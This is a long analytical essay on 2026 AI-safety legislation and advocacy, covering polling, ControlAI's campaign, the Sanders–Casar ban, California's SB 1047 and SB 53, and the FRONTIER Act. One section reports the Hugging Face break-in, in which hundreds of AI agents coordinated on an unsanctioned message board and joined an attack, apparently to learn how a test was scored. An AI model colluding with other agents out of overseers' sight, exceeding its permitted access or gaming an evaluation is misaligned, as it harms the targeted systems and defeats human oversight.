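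No published study appears to vary how much people learn about an AI proposal while keeping the proposal the same. Such a study would not be difficult to run using Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act. One group would read only that the government should check dangerous models before release. A second would also read that the NSA would do the checking and how long it would have. A third would also learn what developers must do with the NSA's recommendations and what happens if the review runs late. A fourth would get all of this and a sample test with a pass mark.

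Half of each group would also read about the likely drawbacks, such as a two-month delay. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 80% to 75%, researchers would need about 1,100 people for each level of detail, or 4,400 altogether. Commercial pollsters can easily recruit that many.

Interpreting the results would be harder. If support fell when a proposal named the NSA, the reason might be distrust of that agency rather than dislike of detail. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need several versions at each level of detail, with different agencies and deadlines. They should also show everyone an opponent's argument and then ask again whether they support the proposal. A detailed proposal might keep more support because its backers can point to its limits, or less because it gives opponents something to quote, as the list of 36 diseases did in 1933.

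### Does support decide votes?

Politicians can safely ignore a popular idea if it doesn't affect how people vote. The November exit polls seem to show that AI affected many people's votes, though voters could call any number of issues major factors. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports, from NBC News, that 23% of voters called AI crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a major factor. In CBS News exit polls (2026), about nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living.

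Very few people choose AI when they can name only one issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% of voters called AI data centres the country's most important issue. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy and three in ten named the state of democracy. Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stronger AI regulation, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash against Republicans.

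News outlets describe the exit-poll question as about "data centers", "AI data centers" or "AI and data centers". Reason says voters' main concern about data centres is the price of electricity. But views on AI and on data centres are related. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose having a data centre nearby, while those who expect it to help society are more open to one. Lau and colleagues interpret the result as a mandate to act on AI, but say it is unclear what form the action will take.

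Campaigning on the issue didn't obviously help either. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Republican candidates had turned against data centres too, which may have left Democrats with little to distinguish them. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to run these adverts.

Voters were much more decisive when they could vote on a specific measure. Opponents won all but two of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, most of which were bans, moratoriums or zoning restrictions. Definite legal text didn't deter these voters, though many had probably read only the ballot question. They also knew what a data centre was and where it might go. A licence for frontier models is far less familiar, so most voters would have to rely on politicians and organisations they trust to judge its details.

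## Do lawmakers respond to draft bills or to simple demands?

Members of Congress have little time to judge the details of a proposal, because each office covers hundreds of subjects with a small staff. Campaigners disagree about how to use a short meeting. Some bring a finished bill, so that a lawmaker who likes it can introduce it. Others bring one memorable demand and ask the lawmaker to support it in public.

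### The arguments for each

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, argued in a series of 2025 essays for drafting policy text. He estimated that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate. As a result, he said, many good ideas were "orphaned" because researchers had published them but nobody had turned them into text and taken it to someone who could adopt it. He listed eleven such ideas, including compulsory insurance for developers, a waiver that would let competitors discuss safety standards without breaking antitrust law, and an international hotline for AI emergencies.

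His main argument is that a list of options takes too much of a politician's time. An office that receives one has to choose an option and work out the details before it can look for co-sponsors, so it will usually move on to something easier. Drafting also forces advocates to make choices. Congressional offices often asked the Center which department would run the regulator in its model bill. The Center's staff learned from employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that NIST doesn't regulate and had no interest in enforcing AI safety rules, so they concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. They could not have learned NIST's position from academic papers, which rarely discuss what an agency wants.

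One commenter replied that a healthy field should have many more ideas than bills, because people need to discard bad ideas at each stage. The commenter thought only three of the eleven proposals were both clearly good and urgent, and worried that some others might backfire, such as easier visas for AI researchers, which could also help spies. Green-Lowe accepted having five or ten ideas for every draft, but objected to spending five or ten times as much effort on ideas as on drafting, which is the harder job.

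Events since then support both. The US–China incident channel is close to the orphaned hotline, and both governments agreed to it without a detailed plan. But the antitrust waiver would have been useful that same month, when the White House Accord directed competitors to meet regularly about standards.

Wiblin agrees that people should draft good laws in advance, but expects a much simpler message to win public support. President Trump opposes binding rules, and Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override his veto. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November. Even if they all supported a bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin guesses that winning those Republican votes will take another shock at least as big as those of summer 2026.

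After such a shock, many legislators who had never worked on AI would have to vote on it and explain their votes to angry constituents. Wiblin thinks the message would be "ban superintelligence". He also points out that current bills try to interfere with companies as little as possible, while the public might then want interference. A draft written for today's Congress could be too weak, which is a good reason to prepare several versions.

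### The Center for AI Policy's record

The Center published its model bill in 2024, presented it to congressional offices and revised it in 2025, but no member of Congress introduced it. Green-Lowe was not especially optimistic that Congress would pass it immediately. The main plan was to have the text ready and make sure people knew about it when a crisis came.

The Center's best claim to influence is S.5616, the December 2024 Senate bill that would have created an AI Safety Review Office. Green-Lowe noted that its lead sponsor, Mitt Romney, had chosen a new office in the Commerce Department, as the Center recommended. This is weak evidence of influence, though, because there were few other plausible places to put the office, and Romney and three other senators had already listed Commerce as a possibility in a framework they published in April 2024, the same month the Center released its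 bill.

The Center's meetings suggest that better bill text would not have solved its main problem. Green-Lowe found that Republican staffers in 2025 were waiting to see the Trump administration's position, though they weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. Proposals to ban or pause superintelligence research did much worse and tended to produce blank stares and a quick end to the meeting. Green-Lowe speculated that changing this might take protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War.

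The Center ran out of money and closed in 2025, despite Green-Lowe's public appeal for donations earlier that year. His essays urged funders to move money from research to advocacy, which would have helped his own organisation, so he was not neutral. But the closure supports his point that a draft bill needs people to promote it. When the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face created the opening the Center had planned for, it had no staff to take its bill back to Congress.

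### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI built its campaign on the demand that had produced the blank stares. Its *Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps: design policies to prevent superintelligence, then ask every relevant official to take a public position on them. The group writes draft bills, but it doesn't start by asking politicians to support one. Its four-sentence UK statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" without specifying who would regulate them or how.

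All the campaign figures come from ControlAI, which began contacting UK politicians in December 2024. By March 2026, it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). ControlAI now reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, and says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials.

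*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the closest thing to an outside check, but it isn't very independent, because both writers belong to a community that ControlAI staff helped found and ControlAI commented on their draft. It reports 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting went on to sign. Email was much less efficient. UK subscribers sent more than 10,000 messages, which produced an estimated five to ten signatories, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

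lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others and rated it among the fastest in recent British politics. That depends on whom they count. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures, and about half of the remaining 93 were members of the House of Lords. That leaves about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won over MPs at the same rate, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 in about a year. ControlAI's result is still impressive for roughly three staff working on an unfamiliar issue, but it isn't exceptional.

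British politicians have also responded to more specific requests from the campaign.

| Request | Level of detail | Support | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a statement calling for binding regulation | Demand | 93 at Westminster, about half of them MPs | By May 2026 |
| Co-sponsor an amendment letting ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency | Bill text | 11 MPs | March 2026 |
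| Sign a letter asking the prime minister to back a bill banning superintelligence | Demand in support of bill text | More than 70 MPs and peers | September 2026 |

The simplest request attracted the most names, but these figures don't establish that its simplicity was the reason. The statement had been open for signatures for more than a year, while an amendment needs only a few sponsors. The September letter also followed a summer of alarming incidents, and nobody has published how many people signed both the letter and the statement.

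Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September. ControlAI had drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer named in ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, the bill defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do to national security if it displaced or evaded human authorities. This avoids comparing a machine's intelligence with a person's, but somebody would still have to judge, before a system tried to displace or evade the authorities, whether it could.

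The signatures have not changed the government's position. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government does not consider the bill the right approach, even though 15 former ministers signed the letter. The government also rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers, who can easily sign a statement but don't control the government's programme. By lgonza's count, the AI industry and its allies had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one.

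### A slogan put into statute

The Sanders–Casar bill began as a demand on 3 September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that they would seek a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development. The Senate bill, S. 5493, followed on 23 September and the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later.

RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) quotes TIME's report that ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one". RedState also repeats an investigative journalist's claim that the US bill was drafted in London, which goes further than TIME's account. Advocacy groups often help with bills, but opponents can use that help to make a bill look foreign or bought. RedState stresses that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, supports ControlAI.

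The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. In Sanders and Casar's first summary, a system qualified if it could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The version in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* requires it to exceed human performance "across most domains". A system that only matched people across many tasks would have met the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

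Critics attacked the idea of a ban before they had the text. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition, and that a ban would stop all improvement in AI. The revised wording leaves most of this criticism unaddressed.

The pause is easier to apply. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already public. After that, developers would have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it.

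Under these conditions, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, whether deliberately or through neglect. A ban on modification might also stop a developer from retraining a public model to fix a safety flaw, unless the bill exempts repairs. Supporters of a pause could easily miss both problems until they read the details.

The bill would also restrict some abilities short of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists "precursor characteristics" such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. Casar said the bill also bans "AI building AI", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so this could restrict current work. The bill would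 affect leading companies immediately, even though its slogan suggests a ban on something that doesn't exist yet.

Individuals who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its federal charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

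The named sponsors are Sanders, an independent, and Democrats including Casar and Yassamin Ansari. Supporters outside Congress include some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive wanted "a more measured approach", so he objected to the policy itself, and more detail would not have won him over.

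"Superintelligence" has another problem as a slogan, because the Trump administration's new term for AI sounds the same. Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage" superintelligence, and a voter who follows his usage could mistake the bill for a ban on AI in general. Casar has already had to reassure people that nobody would take away their ChatGPT.

### The employees' letter

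More than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a different request on 28 July 2026. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It asked only for the ability to slow down if the world needed to, and didn't call for a ban or endorse a bill, so employees who thought a slowdown was unnecessary could still sign.

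This probably made the letter easier to support than the Sanders–Casar bill, which only a few employees endorsed by name. It also made the letter harder for Congress to act on. A representative can co-sponsor H.R. 10538, but the letter named no agency to build the tools and no budget to pay for them. A short bill could have specified both without committing anyone to a pause.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in do the work?

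A simpler explanation for the political activity in late 2026 is that a frightening incident prompted it. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The messages gave politicians unusually vivid material. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes one agent's conclusion, "Sacrifice rational", and emphasises that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice the breach. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, a less dramatic motive. But a senator can make people uneasy by quoting agents that discuss sacrificing themselves, without explaining the benchmark.

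Lawmakers reacted quickly to the disclosure, and the AI Kill Switch Act appeared two days later. On 9 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the incident when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST develop ways to track and control agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That month, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills because agents had escaped from controlled environments, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports. Wiblin thinks that little else built as much support in Congress as the hacks and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

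Campaigners and legislators were already making progress before the public knew about the break-in. The British amendment on emergency shutdowns dates from March, ControlAI had its 125 signatories by May, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft.

The ban in the United States is harder to judge. ControlAI had been briefing Congress since mid-2025, but Sanders and Casar announced their bill only after the incident and cited it as a reason. The briefings may have made them receptive, or they might have reached the same position from the news alone. ControlAI helped with the text, but that better explains how they had a bill ready within three weeks of their announcement than why they wanted one.

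The break-in also didn't overcome determined opposition. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. By early December, the break-in had led to new bills, letters and speeches, but no federal law.

A simple demand has one advantage when events move fast, because campaigners can repeat it as new events occur. In November, Meta's AI chief warned that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Ansari responded by calling again for a pause and a ban. She didn't need to change the bill, whereas the sponsors of a narrower bill might have had to rewrite it to cover a new danger.

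### Money and sponsors

Campaign money could also explain how lawmakers behave. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu examines two political groups that spend heavily on AI policy. Leading the Future, whose backers include investors and executives who oppose strict rules, had supported 28 candidates, and 25 of the 26 whose primaries were over had won. Public First Action, which favours stronger safeguards, had supported candidates in 11 races and lost one.

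Both groups' candidates nearly always won, which suggests that the groups mostly picked likely winners. The exception on the safety side was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and lost a congressional primary after Leading the Future opposed him. Other legislators may take his loss as a warning against sponsoring detailed AI bills, though one primary isn't enough evidence that the spending against him decided the result.

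*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) provides clearer evidence of the effect of money. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and randomly chose whether to reveal that the attendees were donors. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when the group revealed this. A drafting campaign with rich supporters could therefore do better than a poor one for reasons unrelated to the text of its bill.

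### How to separate these explanations

An AI group could run a similar experiment to test whether detail matters, sending half of the 535 congressional offices a short demand and the other half the same demand with a bill attached. If 10% of the first group responded favourably, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 19% in the second. It would probably not detect a smaller one. Offices talk to each other, so some in the first group might also see the bill.

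ControlAI could test the effect of events more easily with records it should already have. It could publish the date of each briefing and signature, then compare the share of uncommitted politicians who signed before the July disclosure with the share who signed after it. If the share rose sharply while the request and the briefing stayed the same, events would be the likely cause. Politicians who agreed to a meeting after July may already have been more worried, so ControlAI should also publish how many refused.

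The effect of a bill's sponsors is harder to separate from the effect of its text, because the people who choose the sponsors usually shape the text too. The new Congress offers a chance to separate them, because all pending bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If Sanders and Casar reintroduced their bill with the same wording and a Republican sponsor, any new support would have to come from something other than the text.

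## What happens to the details as a bill moves?

Sponsors rewrite most bills to win over a company, a governor or a committee chair, and they give up some details much sooner than others. Since 2024, sponsors of frontier AI bills have mostly kept duties to publish and report but have often dropped the power to block a release. The hardest fight in Congress has been over preemption rather than how models are tested.

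### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm, and required them to have a way to shut the model down. Early versions would also have created a state agency to oversee developers and made it perjury to lie about compliance.

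Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in July 2024, and Wiener accepted many of them. He dropped the proposed agency and the perjury penalty, and stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties before a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress, and Newsom vetoed it. The amendments didn't address his stated objection, which was that the bill singled out models by their size.

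Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside verification. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, included the first three. A July version also required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

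| | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Not required |
| Outside audit | Yearly, from 2026 | Not required |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
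| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute; 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation was $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53.

The duties that survived are still substantial. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, a developer must describe how it protects unreleased model weights, review its safety framework every year, and publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a model.

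### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's RAISE Act lost much the same provisions. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the top fine to $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California usually allows 15 days. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide to the new state rules.

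Illinois then included in its SB 315 the yearly outside audit that California had removed. The legislature passed the bill within weeks of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. The announcement may have made an audit easier to accept than it had been in California, though legislators had also had longer to get used to the idea.

Most of what Utah's HB 286 would have required was already law in California. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast. Those whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users, and could foreseeably be used by minors, would also have had to publish a child protection plan. On 12 February, after the bill had cleared its House committee, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader and called the bill "unfixable".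 That left its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, with nothing to negotiate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he withdrew the bill and plans to bring it back.

The White House objected to the state regulating AI at all, so better drafting would not have saved HB 286. The dispute doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, although voters may have had other reasons to prefer him.

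### How 90 days became 30

By May 2026, White House officials had spent weeks negotiating an executive order that would invite developers to submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives beside him.

Trump cancelled a few hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. According to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026), Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary vetting would act as a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

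Sacks was objecting to what the text might become. He had some basis for this, because Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, had suggested an FDA-like system a week earlier. On the other side, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, wrote to Trump that same week asking him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. A few phone calls influenced him more than their letter did. The day after he cancelled, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted government testing.

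Trump signed the order on 2 June. Loring, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared it with the May draft in *Oversight by Invitation* and found one change that mattered, a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also includes a clause stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. The clause binds the agencies carrying out the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

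Loring and colleagues take the cut as a sign that the administration saw the review as harmful to competitiveness rather than as a safeguard. That is plausible but hard to check, since nobody has published how long the tests take. The timing of the review probably matters more than its length. The 30 days come before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, so the developer has a lot of control over when the period begins.

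The order's new figure of 30 days has lasted. Hassabis's July plan for a standards body and Gottheimer and Lawler's November bill both start with it. Neither is known to have copied the order, but its figure was the obvious one to start from.

### From the June draft to the November revision

Two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined rules for frontier developers with sections on jobs, cybersecurity and research. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill. The sponsors split most of it into 11 smaller bills, which the House Science Committee passed in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

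The frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Trahan's office published a section-by-section summary of each version, and the two differ a good deal.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO? | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
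| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None | Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model |
| Whistleblowers | Reinstatement and double back pay | No section on them |
| Oversight body | CAISI, with $100 million a year | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, with no sum set |
| State laws overridden | Any that specifically regulate how developers build models, for three years | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |

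CAISI lost the most. The House Science Committee approved a bill that would give it $20 million a year, a fifth of what the June draft offered.

The emergency power was the biggest addition. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models may have had more to do with it than the Hugging Face break-in, because the same section would bar officials from using any other power to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in the week of the bill's introduction, and one co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited it in the announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But the bill's text is dated 22 July, which left little time to write an emergency procedure from scratch. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as the result of seven weeks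 of careful revision rather than a panicked response.

On 19 November, Trahan published another summary, of a revised bill whose full text she has not released. State laws that protect people more than the federal one would stay in force, and federal officials could order a developer to make corrections, where the July text relied mostly on an IVO's advice. Democrats had won the House on 3 November, so Trahan, a Democrat, could now expect a majority that had never liked overriding state laws, and she had less need to keep Republican support.

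The same day, two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, add an outside check on developers' work, and give the government a limited emergency power. The proposal is close to the FRONTIER Act. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Maloy, who represents Utah, stressed that her state could set its own safeguards. The sponsors published the outline before the bill text so that experts could still influence the text. Cavers thought the drafters of the 1933 food and drug bill should have taken this step too.

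### Why preemption decides so much

The June draft drew objections from both sides, mostly over the section that would preempt, or override, state laws. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reports that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to override more state laws than the draft did. House Democrats' commission on AI refused to use the draft as a starting point for negotiations. Unions and consumer groups opposed the override, while two technology trade groups supported the draft, according to Tech Policy Press. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state.

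In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concludes that its preemption clause would make the draft do more harm than good.

Preemption matters this much because it is what the industry would get in return. The leading developers already publish safety frameworks, and California requires them to. A federal law that repeated those duties would add little to their obligations, but it wouldn't benefit them much unless it also freed them from dozens of other state laws. For opponents, preemption would mean giving up existing state laws, the only binding rules in the country, for federal rules that nobody has written yet.

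They also had reason to be suspicious. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill failed later that year. In December, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In his March 2026 framework, he asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). None of these proposals included serious safety duties for developers. The June draft did, but many people had already made up their minds about preemption.

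Suppose Illinois began requiring an outside audit every six months instead of every year. The June draft would have blocked that for three years. The July bill's clause is narrower but would also block it, possibly for longer, because Trahan's summary mentions no expiry date. Under the November revision, the Illinois rule would probably survive because it is stricter. A state law protecting children who use chatbots would survive under all three versions.

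The July wording is also ambiguous about existing state laws. It bars "new substantive obligations", which suggests they could stay, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets of the clause. If the clause displaced California's law at once, developers could be subject to neither that law's framework requirement nor the federal one for up to a year, because the federal requirement starts a year after enactment.

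A floor avoids that problem, but someone then has to decide which law is more protective. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while the FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours. But California requires a report within 24 hours when the danger is imminent, so its law is weaker for most incidents and stronger for the most urgent ones. A court's answer might depend on whether it compared the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

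Companies may not think a federal floor is worth having, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's law and would have federal duties as well. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one harmonised national approach. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The figure depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is a poor guide to the cost of three frontier safety laws.

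There is some room for compromise on preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president had called the June version a "generational mistake", now lists narrow, conditional preemption among its principles.

### Leaving the hard parts for later

Congress can avoid some disputes by writing a duty into law and leaving an agency to define the terms and choose the tests. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, said that disclosure and third-party auditing already have support from both large developers and safety advocates. The two groups would agree much less about which audit results should count as a failure, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't require them to settle that.

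The U.S. House text gives the new Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to finish three sets of rules, which cover developers' risk frameworks, the IVOs, and how much a model or framework must change to trigger new duties.

The 180-day deadline leaves very little time. The Under Secretary would have to publish proposed rules, invite comments, consider them and issue final rules with reasons. A 60-day comment period would leave 120 days for everything else. The 180 days would also start before the Secretary of Commerce had appointed an Under Secretary or anyone had hired staff.

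The 2022 law on cyber incidents shows how a precise requirement can be delayed when Congress leaves key definitions to an agency. The law told critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to define which companies and incidents it covered. The requirement would bind nobody until the agency finished its rule. The agency had two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finish it. Its April 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations, and many businesses complained that it was far too broad. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline, and the definitions were still unsettled in mid-2026.

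The FRONTIER Act would be less exposed to delays in rulemaking in one respect. Large developers would have to publish a framework after a year even if the rules were late, because the bill itself lists what the framework must cover. But no IVO could get a licence until the licensing rules existed, so a delay would weaken the outside check more than the publication requirement.

Delegation also gives power to whoever runs the agency. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, the Trump administration would write the rules. In its March framework, the administration opposed creating any new federal body to make rules for AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). A Democrat who votes for the bill hoping for strict tests could easily get weak or late ones.

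Congress has dealt with reluctant agencies before by putting a default in the statute. In 1984, it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and barred companies from burying any waste that still lacked a standard in May 1990. This gave industry a strong reason to want the standards finished, and the agency issued the last of them on time. An AI bill could set a basic test that would apply until Commerce published a better one. The sponsors would then have to agree on that test before the vote, a dispute they can avoid by leaving the test to Commerce.

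### Sixty votes, then a veto

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Democrats will have 56 in January, so they need four Republicans. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get those four votes, and names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republicans who have pushed for action.

A veto is the bigger obstacle, and preemption makes it harder to build the bipartisan coalition needed to override one. Keeping stronger state laws would please Democrats but probably lose Republicans who agree with Scalise, and broad preemption of state laws would do the reverse. Wiblin expects that, at today's level of concern, a bill able to survive a veto might be too weak to be much use.

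Committee politics could slow a bill further. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees. Without the panel, a broad bill would again have to pass through several committees, and each could change it.

Sponsors can get around a veto threat by adding a measure to a bill the president can't easily refuse, as the backers of the chip bills are trying to do. Wiblin's first choice of measure to add this way is proper funding for CAISI, which Congress could approve without settling preemption or deciding what standards a model must meet.
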